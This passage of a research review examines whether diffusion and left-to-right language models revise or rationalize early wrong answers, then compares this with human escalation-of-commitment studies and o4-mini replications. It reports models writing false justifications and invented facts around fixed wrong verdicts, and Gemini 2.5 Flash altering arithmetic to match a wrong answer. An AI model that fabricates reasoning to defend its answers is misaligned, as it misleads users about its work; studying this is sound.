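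Results for writing from scratch were mixed. The small model improved on HumanEval but did worse on MBPP than before fine-tuning, and the 8-billion-parameter model did not improve at all. A 16-billion-parameter model scored 47.8% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 44.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. That gain is not much larger than the uncertainty in a single run.

The researchers also gave the altered programs to GPT-4.1 nano, a small left-to-right model from OpenAI. It repaired 79% of them when it wrote only the edits and 80% when it rewrote the whole function. This was slightly more than any of the diffusion models repaired, though they needed far fewer passes. A left-to-right model can therefore repair these errors without changing text in place, at least when someone else's program is in the prompt. The comparison doesn't show which way of generating text is better, because the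 models differ in size and training.

### Detecting a failed program without repairing it

A model's activations may contain information about errors that its probabilities don't. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, looked for such information in six diffusion models that write code. They had each model attempt the same programming problems several times and ran the programs. They then built a probe as Cox and colleagues did, by subtracting the average activations for failing programs from the average for passing ones. They measured how often the probe ranked a passing program above a failing one for the same problem. Because both programs attempt the same problem, the probe can't succeed just by recognizing hard problems. At the best layer of each model, the probe ranked the passing program higher 67% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

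The probe also worked when right and wrong programs looked almost the same. The researchers made small changes that altered what a program does, such as replacing "<" with "<=". For DiffuCoder, a model with 7 billion parameters, the probe ranked the right program above the wrong one 67% to 69% of the time, so it must pick up more than differences in style.

However, the model's own output contained nearly the same information. In a comparison on 19 problems, the probe for DiffuCoder reached 84.2%, and a measure of the model's certainty about its tokens reached 83.8%. The researchers also chose the probe's best layer using the same data they used to report its results, which makes the probe look slightly better than it is.

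Left-to-right models contain a similar signal, so it is not unique to diffusion. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe reached 67.7% and the model's own confidence reached 70.3%. Qwen3-Coder also gave a clear signal, but the result for GLM-4.5-Air was close to chance. These three models differ in their training as well as their design, so the comparison cannot show whether diffusion makes errors easier to detect.

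Miglani and colleagues then tried to improve DiffuCoder's programs by pushing its activations along the direction. Without intervention, 43.3% of programs passed. Pushing towards "passing" lowered this to 38.8%, and pushing towards "failing" lowered it to 29.8%. Pushing in random directions had almost no effect. In a second test with 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without intervention, 14 with a push towards "passing" and five with a push towards "failing". When the push towards "passing" was applied only to positions that were still blank, the model again solved 15.

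The direction evidently affects the model, since pushing the model the wrong way along it does real damage. But two failing programs may need completely different repairs, such as a new operator in one and an added line in the other. An average over many failures contains no information about which repair a particular program needs. Yuan and colleagues had the same problem with left-to-right reasoning models.

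BackPlay and the new loss of Zhang, Peng and colleagues make better use of such signals because they score each token separately, which makes it possible to mask a suspect token without changing the rest. But these scores are of limited use when an error is spread over many tokens, as it was in the faulty programs the models wrote themselves.

### When the wrong words support each other

Most of these experiments count wrong tokens in code or wrong final answers in mathematics. In rationalization, a false claim fits the text around it, so a method that looks for badly fitting tokens may miss the claim.

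The earlier example of a perfect learner shows why. In its training data, the 5% of texts that answer "No" all date the bridge to 1893, and the rest give 1883. Suppose a diffusion model has learned this data perfectly and has written "No" and "1893". Each token has a probability of 100% given the other, so a method that blanks improbable tokens leaves both. An ideal PRISM-style scorer would also give both high scores.

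Blanking only the "No" or only the date, 1893, wouldn't help either, because the model would restore it to match the other. The program has to blank both at once, and then the model writes the right answer with the right date 95% of the time. Random remasking at a rate of 10% blanks both in only 1% of steps.

The ability to change any token doesn't by itself remove a false justification. Like a left-to-right model, a diffusion model can keep a wrong "No" because the rest of the text makes it probable. But real models are not perfect learners, and rewards for right answers, like those in RemeDi's training, could teach a model to reconsider an answer together with its reasons.

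## Answers and justifications in diffusion models

A diffusion model can work on an answer and its justification together, so it can revise a wrong answer before anyone sees it. Developers have published examples of models doing this. In controlled tests, though, masked diffusion models often settle on the answer before they generate most of the reasoning. When the experimenter fixed a wrong verdict in place, one such model argued for it about half the time.

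### Demonstrations of self-correction

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion*, the page introducing an experimental model of that name, says that the model "corrects errors during generation". *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) makes the same claim for the later model, but recommends the left-to-right Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

In the conference talk *Text Diffusion*, O'Donoghue (2026) showed Gemini Diffusion solving an arithmetic problem whose answer is 39. The model wrote its answer above its working. The draft gave the answer as 60 after one pass through the network, 49 after two, and 39 after three, when the working was complete. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* has two similar examples, which compare DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, with written reasoning switched off in both models.

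| Problem | Diffusion model's drafts | Left-to-right models |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, answer 39 | 60, 49, 39 | GPT-4o: 40, then an apology and 39. Gemini 2.5 Flash: 42, with the claim that 36 + 3 is 42 |
| Arithmetic, answer −25 | −1, −15, −25 | Gemma 4: −1, then correct working and an open correction |
| Can a frog that hops 5 feet at a time cross a pond if the pad at 20 feet sends it back? Answer no | "Yes", "No" | Gemma 4: "Yes", then an explanation of why it is impossible |

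The left-to-right models handled their mistakes in different ways. GPT-4o openly corrected itself, as did Gemma 4 on the arithmetic problem. In the frog puzzle, Gemma 4 claimed that the frog could avoid the 20-foot mark, then explained why it couldn't, but never withdrew its "Yes". Only Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its arithmetic to fit its answer, writing 36 + 3 = 42. It would almost certainly reject that equation in a separate conversation, so this looks like rationalization. O'Donoghue calls this a flaw of left-to-right models, but GPT-4o generates text in the same order and corrected its answer.

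These examples show that a diffusion model can silently replace a wrong answer, but not how often it does so, because the developers chose them. They also compare Gemini Diffusion's 60, a provisional guess from a single pass, with GPT-4o's 40, which was permanent as soon as the model wrote it. A left-to-right model can also drop a first guess if it reasons before it answers, and O'Donoghue acknowledges that reasoning first fixes the problem.

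DiffusionGemma doesn't always revise a wrong answer either. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first. Its leading guess went from 12 to 9 to 8, which is correct (9 would also be right if 400 counted). In other cases, the model "locked in" an early answer before it had finished the reasoning. This was common when a new answer would have taken up a different number of tokens and so shifted all the later words. Engels and colleagues suggest that the model can correct an answer only if it stays uncertain about it until the reasoning is complete. They leave open how often it fails.

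That condition may be hard to meet for factual claims. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) finds that DiffusionGemma's confidence when it settles on a token predicts whether its answer is correct on math problems but not on factual recall questions. The model may therefore be as confident in a wrong date as in the right one.

More opportunities to revise may not help. *Sumi* (2026) gave a model trained on random-token noise up to seven extra passes over text it had already completed. The model overwrote a token in 58% to 100% of the revision steps, but mostly changed it back afterwards. At most 1% of the final tokens differed, no more than one answer in 30 changed, and accuracy stayed the same. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) similarly finds that a masked diffusion model usually keeps its own wrong tokens unless it has had special training.

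### A wrong verdict and its justification

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested more directly whether a diffusion model rationalizes. LLaDA-8B received a real-world claim and some evidence, then generated a verdict ("True" or "False") and a short justification. The claims came from the 500-claim development set of AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark. LLaDA filled in one token per step and could not revise it later.

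The model settled on its verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first, so the order on the page had little effect on the order in which the model filled the positions. Its verdict was right 86.2% of the time when the verdict came first and 89.0% when the justification came first.

Devasier then fixed the wrong verdict in place and let LLaDA write the justification around it. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, graded the results:

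- In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the wrong verdict and supported the right one.
- In 37%, it supported the wrong verdict through faulty reasoning.
- In 13%, it relied on invented facts.
- The remaining 6% had other faults.

Devasier counts the last three groups, 56% in total, as rationalization. Without the "other" group, the share is 50%.

One true claim was that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence mentioned no dates. LLaDA wrote that the date was wrong and that she was confirmed on September 26. That was the day the president announced her nomination, so the model may have confused the two events. Asking it for the date separately would show whether it could give the correct one, but Devasier did not do this. Some of the 56% may therefore be due to missing knowledge. Devasier also doesn't report how often LLaDA's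 justifications contain such errors when the verdict is correct.

The experiment can't show whether diffusion models rationalize less than left-to-right ones, because Devasier did not repeat it on a left-to-right model. This would have been easy to do by starting the model's response with the wrong verdict. Zhang's results can't serve as the comparison, because the GPT models were justifying their own mistakes, while LLaDA was writing around a wrong verdict it had been given.

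The result shows that the ability to fill positions in any order does not by itself prevent false justifications. It doesn't apply to models that can remask or overwrite a verdict, because LLaDA could not change the verdict here.

Devasier also tried making LLaDA wait. The program blocked the verdict until the model had filled a certain share of the justification.

| Justification filled before the verdict | Accuracy |
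|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first 10 to 16 tokens were mostly formatting, which explains why the shortest delay did no harm. With longer delays, LLaDA often favored the right verdict early but reversed it as the justification grew. Devasier calls this refinement drift.

To confirm that the justification influences the verdict, Devasier gave LLaDA the justifications it had written around the wrong verdicts, blanked out words such as "true" and "false", and had it fill in only the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3% with these justifications and 97.1% with justifications written by people, so LLaDA can use good justifications even though it writes poor ones.

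The 57.3% accuracy combines 17.2% on true claims with 73.4% on false ones, which implies that about 71% of the claims were false. A program that always answered "False" would have done about as well as LLaDA did after the longest delay. Devasier's accuracy figures for the delays don't separate true claims from false ones, so we can't rule out that the model just drifted towards one answer.

The justifications were also very short. Devasier limited the whole output to 64 tokens, about 48 of them for the justification, because longer justifications often revealed the verdict. All results come from single runs. LLaDA's procedure is deterministic, so repeating a run would not change the results, but rewording the prompt might.

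### Mathematical answers that come too early

Delaying the answer has the opposite effect in mathematics. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, recorded when each token became permanent in three masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B. They compare two times, each a fraction of the whole process:

g = t* − τ

Here t* is the median time at which the answer's tokens become permanent, and τ is the same median for the reasoning printed before the answer. They call a response "answer-first" if g is negative, and they call reasoning that becomes permanent after the answer "backfill". For example, if the answer becomes permanent when 20 of 100 reasoning tokens are permanent, the backfill is 80%.

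They compared unrestricted generation with a rule called frontier gating, which lets the model fill only the 16 positions starting at its leftmost blank. On 1,069 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, frontier gating raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy from 76.9% to 82.5%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share of answer-first responses from 15.9% to 24.5% and lowered unrestricted accuracy to 74.3%. With the same addition and frontier gating, accuracy was 83.2%.

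Gating helped most when the answer had come too early. Without the added sentence, it corrected 59.5% of the errors in answer-first responses and 16.4% of the errors in other responses. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) also finds that order matters on these problems. Filling only the leftmost blanks improved accuracy by 3 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model. Filling one token at a time instead of several changed accuracy by at most two points.

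Yeom and colleagues then varied the available space on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The gains in the table are in percentage points.

| Space for the response | LLaDA-8B: backfill | Gain from gating | LLaDA-1.5: backfill | Gain from gating | Dream-7B: backfill | Gain from gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 80% | 9.3 | 84% | 13.0 | 2% | 3.2 |
| 512 tokens | 77% | 8.1 | 80% | 6.9 | 2% | 2.4 |
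| 1,024 tokens | 2% | 0.4 | 6% | 4.9 | 1% | 5.3 |

When space is limited, the LLaDA models write about four-fifths of their reasoning after settling on an answer. Dream, which was adapted from a left-to-right model, writes almost all of its reasoning before settling on one. That adaptation may explain the difference, but the models also differ in design and data.

Gating changes the order of the whole response, so these results don't isolate the effect of the early answer. To isolate that effect, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions. The models had 280 blanks for their reasoning, followed by one blank for the letter of the answer. In one condition, the researchers kept the model from filling the answer blank until step 140, about halfway through. In the control condition, they instead blocked a reasoning blank that the model would otherwise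 have filled at about the same time as the answer.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer beat delaying a reasoning token by 2.5, 2.2 and 13.9 percentage points, so the benefit depends on which token is delayed. Compared with no delay, delaying the answer corrected 18.0% of Dream's answers and changed 3.6% from right to wrong.

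The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because reserving a blank for the answer seems to lead the models to fill it early. Dream settled its answer 0.7% of the way through generation on this task, compared with 42% on MATH-500.

In *HiLo-RD*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied why a short response window leads to early answers. They selected 155 cases in which LLaDA-8B gave a wrong answer with room for 512 tokens and a right one with room for 1,024. In the shorter window, the model filled in part of an answer near the end before it had worked out the intermediate steps, even though a correct solution would have fit. The remaining blank positions then drew more on this fragment and less on the reasoning already written. Their attention to the end of the window rose by 1.9 percentage points immediately and by 4.2 points after another 32 steps.

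The researchers restarted generation from just before the model filled the end of the window and blocked those positions for the first tenth of the remaining steps. The model now solved 67 of the 155 cases (43.2%), compared with 47 (30.3%) in a control condition that changed the order without singling out the end of the window. The researchers had selected cases that the model had got wrong but was able to solve, so almost any disturbance would rescue some of them. The difference of 12.9 points is therefore a better measure of the delay's effect than the 43.2%. The test can't show how many right answers such a delay would spoil.

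Training can also reduce the problem. Li and colleagues trained LLaDA to produce the same internal states in the short window as it had in the long one. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 68.8% to 78.2%, and its responses became about a quarter shorter.

### Why delay helps in one task and hurts in another

In a mathematics problem, the answer depends on intermediate results. A model that has not yet written them down must compute them within a few passes through the network. In Devasier's task, the prompt already contains the evidence, and the model can often reach a verdict by comparing it with the claim. Writing the justification first then adds little information and gives the model more chances to go wrong. Devasier suggests that, because of this difference, delaying the answer might not hurt in mathematics. Left-to-right models showed a similar contrast between the flight problems and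 the image task.

The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to the subject. Yeom and colleagues gave the models 280 tokens for reasoning and put the answer after it. Devasier allowed about 48 tokens and apparently put the verdict first, since the accuracy without a delay matches the figure for that format. With the delay, LLaDA had to justify a verdict that was still blank. Devasier also had no control that delayed some other token. A fairer comparison would use the same layout, token limit and control for both tasks.

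An answer that a diffusion model settles on early can still be correct. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) reports that LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B could complete up to 99% of cases correctly in half the usual number of steps. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) finds that on harder questions, masked diffusion models can fill in the reasoning before the answer, even when the prompt asks for the answer to appear above it. According to Yeom and colleagues, this happens because difficult answers take longer to become certain.

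None of the mathematics experiments shows how often the models invent reasons to fit an early answer. The experiments count right answers, and Yeom and colleagues point out that backfill does not measure whether the reasoning is valid. Reasoning written after a wrong answer could defend that answer, or it could be correct and contradict the answer, as in many of LLaDA2.1's failures on Chinese school mathematics problems.

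### Do diffusion models make more false claims?

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) found that diffusion models made more false claims than similar left-to-right models. If left-to-right generation were the main source of false claims, the diffusion models should have made fewer. The paper compared LLaDA-8B with Llama 3 8B, which has a similar size and design, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5 7B, which Dream's developers started from. All four were base models without chat training.

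The models answered 5,000 factual questions, wrote long responses to 250 prompts about Wikipedia topics, and described 2,000 animals, plants and medicines that do not exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the responses, and its grades matched those of human annotators 88% of the time.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, leaving out refusals | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
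| Supported claims in long responses | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Nonexistent things treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

The diffusion model did worse on every measure in both pairs. The difference was smaller between Dream and Qwen, which are the better-matched pair because Dream started from Qwen's weights.

Guo and Tan also had annotators label 200 faulty outputs from the diffusion models for three types of failure. An output could have more than one type.

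| Type of failure | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination: the text stops abruptly or breaks into pieces | 18% | 13% |
| Incomplete denoising: the text contains meaningless fragments | 60% | 44% |
| Context intrusion: the text switches to an unrelated topic | 38% | 58% |

Guo and Tan's explanation for context intrusion resembles rationalization in reverse. In their account, the model fills a later position with a common but irrelevant word, such as a programming term, and then writes text that leads up to it. If so, a diffusion model can adapt its text to a mistake that comes later in the passage. But Guo and Tan inferred this from reading the outputs and did not test it by removing the stray word.

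They attribute part of the overall result to the models' inability to change tokens they have already filled. This too is a hypothesis, because they did not test models that can remask or overwrite tokens. Giving the models more steps for the long responses, from 128 up to 1,024, helped Dream but not LLaDA, which fills its positions mostly from left to right anyway.

The comparison has other weaknesses. LLaDA and Llama were trained on different data, and turning Qwen into Dream required further training that may have changed the model's knowledge. Guo and Tan also had the models generate up to 1,024 tokens as a single block, which their training had not prepared them for. Some of the failures may disappear when the models generate shorter blocks, as they often do in practice.

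Results for chat models were mixed. LLaDA2.0-mini treated only 39% of the nonexistent things as real, compared with 80% for Ling-mini-2.0, the left-to-right model its developers built it from. But its refusals often used the same stock phrases, so it may have learned to refuse more readily rather than to detect when it lacks information. The two models answered factual questions incorrectly about equally often (90% and 91%).

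Comparing writing orders within one model avoids differences in knowledge between models. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this with Dimple, a diffusion model that describes images. When Dimple wrote in a left-to-right style instead of its usual, freer order, the share of objects it mentioned that were not in the image fell from 19.6% to 16.2%, and the rate of language errors fell from 13.8% to 2.0%. The experiment tested the order in which Dimple fills in text, not its ability to revise it, and inventing an object is different from defending an earlier mistake.

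No published study appears to have compared how well a left-to-right model and a diffusion model recover from the same early error when both have the same size and data and comparable training. Vicentino came closest to matching the models, but compared how quickly they learned and how varied their stories were. DiffusionGemma can write either way, so researchers could start its response with a wrong "No", then let it continue from left to right in one condition and revise the whole canvas in the other. They could then check each supporting claim in a new conversation.

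## Human and AI experiments on escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing plan. Language models may have learned it from human-written training text, but psychologists have had trouble replicating the classic experiment on it. When OpenAI's o4-mini took the same test, it cut funding for its failing choice. It escalated mainly when two agents decided together as equals or when it played a character with a personal stake.

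### Staw's investment task

The psychologist Barry Staw introduced the idea of escalation of commitment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). About 240 business students played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. They first read ten years of figures for two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, and chose one to receive $10 million for research and development. In the second stage, set five years later, they saw new results and divided another $20 million between the divisions as they liked.

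Half of the students skipped the first stage and read that another executive had made the choice. Staw also varied whether the funded division, whichever one it was, had recovered or kept declining.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports Staw's finding that students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division an average of 64.8% of the new money, or about $13.0 million, after bad results. After good results, they gave it 46.0%, or about $9.2 million. The difference was smaller among students who had inherited the choice. Staw attributed the pattern to self-justification, in which people keep investing to prove to themselves or others that their first decision was sound.

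The students may have thought that a struggling division needed the money more. That would explain why even a successful division got less than half, but not why it mattered who had made the first choice.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Armstrong's team used Staw's case materials but changed the investment from research to advertising or product design. All 365 participants made the first choice themselves. Across seven comparisons, they gave their original division an average of 54% of the money after bad results and 55% after good ones. In five of the seven, they gave it less after bad results, the opposite of escalation. Armstrong's team also cites an earlier replication by Singer and Singer, in which 96 participants gave a failing division 46%.

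Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, stayed closer to Staw's original experiment. They translated his case into Polish and analyzed answers from another 365 people. Participants gave more money to successful divisions, but who had made the first choice had no detectable effect.

This replication left out a step in which Staw's students explained their first choice in writing. Białek and colleagues dropped it because writing the explanation might improve people's memory of the case. The step matters for the comparison with language models because a model that opens with a wrong "No" usually goes on to write reasons for it. If writing reasons commits people to a choice, the Polish replication removed part of the cause. But Armstrong's participants explained their choices in writing and didn't escalate either.

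FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page that tracks replications of Staw's study, lists the Polish experiment as a failed replication and a 2022 experiment by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as a mixed one. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for the effects Staw reported.

The wider literature offers more support for escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. Past spending can have this effect even if personal responsibility has little effect. However, a meta-analysis can overstate an effect if journals prefer to publish experiments that find one.

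### Why people escalate

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, studied the effect of past spending on decisions. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can recover, so it should not affect later decisions. Their best-known story concerns an airline company developing a plane that radar cannot detect, while a competitor launches a faster and cheaper one. Some participants read that the company's $10 million project was already 90% finished, and others read that an employee had just proposed spending $1 million on such a plane. The story either addressed the participant as the company's president or described a company called Acme.

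| Share who would spend the last $1 million | "You are the president" | Acme Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Project 90% finished | 85% (41 of 48) | 64% (37 of 58) |
| Nothing spent yet | 17% (10 of 60) | 5% (2 of 37) |

Past spending made a very large difference in both versions. Addressing the participant as president also multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 3.3 for the unfinished project and 3.5 for the new one. Because these increases are similar, being addressed as president may have made people keener on the plane in general rather than more defensive about money already spent. The gap between 85% and 64% for the unfinished project may therefore not be evidence for self-justification. However, the 3.5 figure is imprecise because the last cell contains only two "yes" answers.

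Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment. They sold season tickets to the first 60 buyers at a university theater, some at the full price of $15 and others at a random discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the discounted groups. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season. The first-half evidence is modest, since both comparisons were significant only in a one-sided test. This result is harder to attribute to self-justification, because everyone had made the same decision to buy.

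Their question about two ski trips is less convincing. Participants imagined they had paid $100 for a trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. The trips fell on the same weekend, and 54% chose Michigan. In a later version, participants imagined they had won a free trip to either destination, and 51% still chose the $100 trip, perhaps because a high price makes a trip seem better.

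In a more recent experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants work for a lottery ticket and then offered to exchange it for a strictly better one. Still, 23% kept their original ticket. The endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more because they own it, explained only about a third of this.

Loss framing is another possible explanation for escalation. According to prospect theory, each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose that losing a total of x million dollars causes pain equal to √x. For an executive who has already lost $9 million, losing another million raises the pain from 3 to about 3.16, while winning a million back lowers it to about 2.83. The relief of 0.17 slightly outweighs the extra pain of 0.16, so an even bet looks attractive. The same bet usually looks bad to someone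 who has lost nothing, because people feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Quitting also turns a possible loss into a certain one, which people particularly dislike. However, loss framing doesn't explain why responsible people escalate more, unless someone who takes over a project counts its losses from zero.

Some apparent sunk-cost effects may occur because a project is nearly complete. The radar project had already cost $9 million, but it was also 90% finished, and people may have wanted to finish the plane rather than justify the money already spent. Later experiments varied spending and completion separately, and their results cast doubt on how robust the sunk-cost effect is.

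Persisting can also be reasonable. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Staw's students had too little information to calculate which division would earn more from new investment, so they could have justified either choice. Research takes years to pay off, so early losses don't prove it has failed. In the product-design experiment, 61% of participants said they would have liked more information. Continuing may be rational for a manager whose career depends on a good record, even when it is bad for the company.

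People may also persist because they revise their beliefs too slowly, which requires no wish to save face. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) studied managers who keep supporting failed products. One cause they consider is "belief inertia distortion", in which an earlier favorable belief keeps too much influence after bad news. It can also affect people who did not make the first decision. This explanation comes closest to what Yang and Jia found in language models, which mostly stood by wrong answers that they internally represented as true.

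### What reduces escalation in people

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to reduce escalation. People escalated less when they had set a minimum target in advance and agreed to change course if the project missed it. They also escalated less when failure was made less threatening, and when they were judged on how they made a decision rather than on how it turned out. A target limits how far someone can reinterpret bad results, while the other two methods weaken the motive for doing so.

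*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people had to explain their judgments to others. People think more self-critically if they learn of this requirement before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience believes. If they learn of it after committing themselves, they tend to look for arguments that support what they have already said, so having to give reasons can make a bad decision harder to abandon.

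Another common suggestion is bringing in a new decision maker. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this in a working organization and found conditional support. They found no support for reducing the risk of failure, which seems inconsistent with Simonson and Staw's result on making failure less threatening. But Armstrong's team describes the 1989 experiment as showing no escalation bias, so there may have been little bias for the remedies to reduce.

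A successor can also take on their predecessor's commitment. *Vicarious Entrapment* argues that this happens when the successor feels psychologically connected to the predecessor, for example after trying to see the situation from their point of view. Replacing a decision maker may therefore not reduce escalation if the successor identifies with them.

Knowing about the bias seems to do little to prevent it. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski question to students who had just learned about sunk costs in an economics course, and 33% of them chose the $100 trip. Among psychology students, the figure was 32% for those who had taken economics and 36% for those who had not. This is weak evidence about whether teaching helps, because the free-trip version casts doubt on whether the question measures sunk costs.

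### A language model takes the test

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to o4-mini, a reasoning model. In 1,000 runs, the model chose a division for the first $10 million and later divided the $20 million. In another 1,000, it played a new executive whose predecessor had made the first choice. In half of the runs in each group, the model was told that the funded division had done well, and in the other half that it had done badly.

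| Who made the first choice | Average given to that division after bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

When the division it had chosen did badly, o4-mini gave that division 23% of the money, while Staw's students gave theirs 65%. In 500 such runs, it never gave the division more than $8 million. It also cut funding slightly more when it had made the first choice itself.

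The responsible model may have cut a failing division more sharply because of a warning in its prompt, rather than because it had made the original choice. Its prompt included a warning that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgment. The model that inherited the choice received no such warning.

The model may also have recognized the task. Staw's study is famous, and the version for inherited choices kept the original dates of 1967 and 1972. A model trained on text about escalation of commitment may give the answer a business textbook recommends. The divisions' results also made the better choice fairly obvious. This may be why o4-mini dropped its earlier choice so readily, whereas the model in the hidden-answer experiment was more likely to keep an answer presented as its own.

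Barkett and colleagues then made o4-mini an adviser to a vice president who proposed either to keep funding the original division or to switch. They mostly treat the percentages as support for the vice president's plan but add them up as support for escalation, which makes the results hard to interpret. If the percentages measure support for the plan, o4-mini endorsed moving money away from a successful division 85.8% of the time, which contradicts its own choices as an investor. On either reading, the model never backed a vice president who wanted to keep funding the failing division after bad results.

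### Two agents deciding together

In the next experiment, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing the money. In all 500 runs, the first choice had gone badly. The agents escalated in 46.2% of runs (115 of 249) when one was the vice president and the other an assistant, and in 99.2% (249 of 251) when they were equals who had to decide together.

This is a reversal for a model that never gave its own failing division more than $8 million when it worked alone. The agents may have reinforced each other's first suggestion, since each wrote its next message with the other's agreement in the prefix. But discussion also made the text longer and changed the instructions. Barkett and colleagues did not test a single agent writing three rounds of notes to itself, so they cannot separate the effect of a partner from that of longer deliberation.

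The amounts of money are also unclear. The paper lists the average share given to Consumer Products as 0.462 for unequal pairs and 0.992 for equal pairs, which are the same numbers as the escalation rates. Together, these shares would give an overall average of about 73%, but the paper reports 48.7%. The counts of escalating pairs are consistent with the paper's statistical test, so the mistake may affect only the averages.

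### Playing a character with something to lose

In the last experiment, o4-mini played a vice president of finance who had championed one division for more than 20 years. That division was now declining while another was gaining ground. The vice president had stock options that depended on the declining division, was worried about their job and reputation, was going through a divorce, and was paying for a child's college education. The model had to divide $50 million between the two divisions.

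Over 2,000 runs, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95%, and at least 60% in more than 97% of runs. Barkett and colleagues interpret this as escalation caused by identity and pressure, but at least two other explanations fit the results.

One is role-play. The prompt asks the model to decide as a person who has strong reasons to stick with a failing division, including sunk costs, reputation and legacy. A novelist who knows that sunk costs are irrelevant might still have this character keep investing, to make the character believable. The result would then show that o4-mini can portray escalation, but not that it is attached to its own decisions, since it had made no earlier decision in this experiment.

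The other is self-interest on the character's behalf. If the stock options depend on the declining division, funding it might make the character richer. An executive who joined the day before with the same options would have the same incentive, so this conflict of interest can lead to the same choice without any commitment to the past.

The experiment had no control condition that could rule these out. The researchers compared the average with an even split, but nothing in the task makes 50% the neutral answer. A better test would change one detail at a time. If the stock options were moved to the other division and the model still favored the one its character had championed, self-interest could not be the reason. Asking the model to advise the executive instead of playing the executive would show how much of the effect depends on the role.

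The 2,000 runs also contain less information than one might expect from so many. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so at least a quarter of the runs gave exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter gave exactly 83.60%. The model seems to have repeated the same few answers, so a few differently worded prompts might have revealed more than hundreds of extra runs.

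All four experiments used one model from April 2025, and no repeat of Staw's task on 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest later work, *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026), tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on pairs of questions that differed only in whether they contained a likely trigger for a bias. For a group of biases that included sunk cost, anchoring, neglect of base rates and a preference for the status quo, the trigger shifted answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the model. These averages don't show the size of the sunk-cost effect by itself.

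Prompts meant to counter these biases lowered the models' accuracy on this group by 4.4%. But the same kind of prompt greatly reduced their tendency to choose whichever option came first. Telling a model about a bias in judgment does not reliably remove it, as was also the case with the economics students.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Staw's participants received clear bad news before they decided whether to continue, but a model that opens with a wrong "No" receives no such feedback before it writes the next sentence. Unless it detects the mistake itself, it has no sign of failure to respond to, so continuing is not escalation of commitment. The human experiments more closely resemble cases where a model continues after a user has objected, or after a program it wrote has failed its tests.

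Most of these experiments also measured how people allocated money rather than whether they invented reasons. Arkes and Blumer came closer to measuring rationalization in one part of the radar-plane study, where they asked people to estimate the plane's chance of financial success on a scale from 0 to 100. The average estimate was 41 among those who read that the project was 90% finished and 34 among those who read that nothing had been spent. Past spending apparently made people more optimistic, but the researchers could not tell whether the optimism led people to continue or people became optimistic to justify continuing. Similarly, when a model gives a false reason and a wrong answer together, it is hard to tell whether the reason led to the answer or was invented to justify it.

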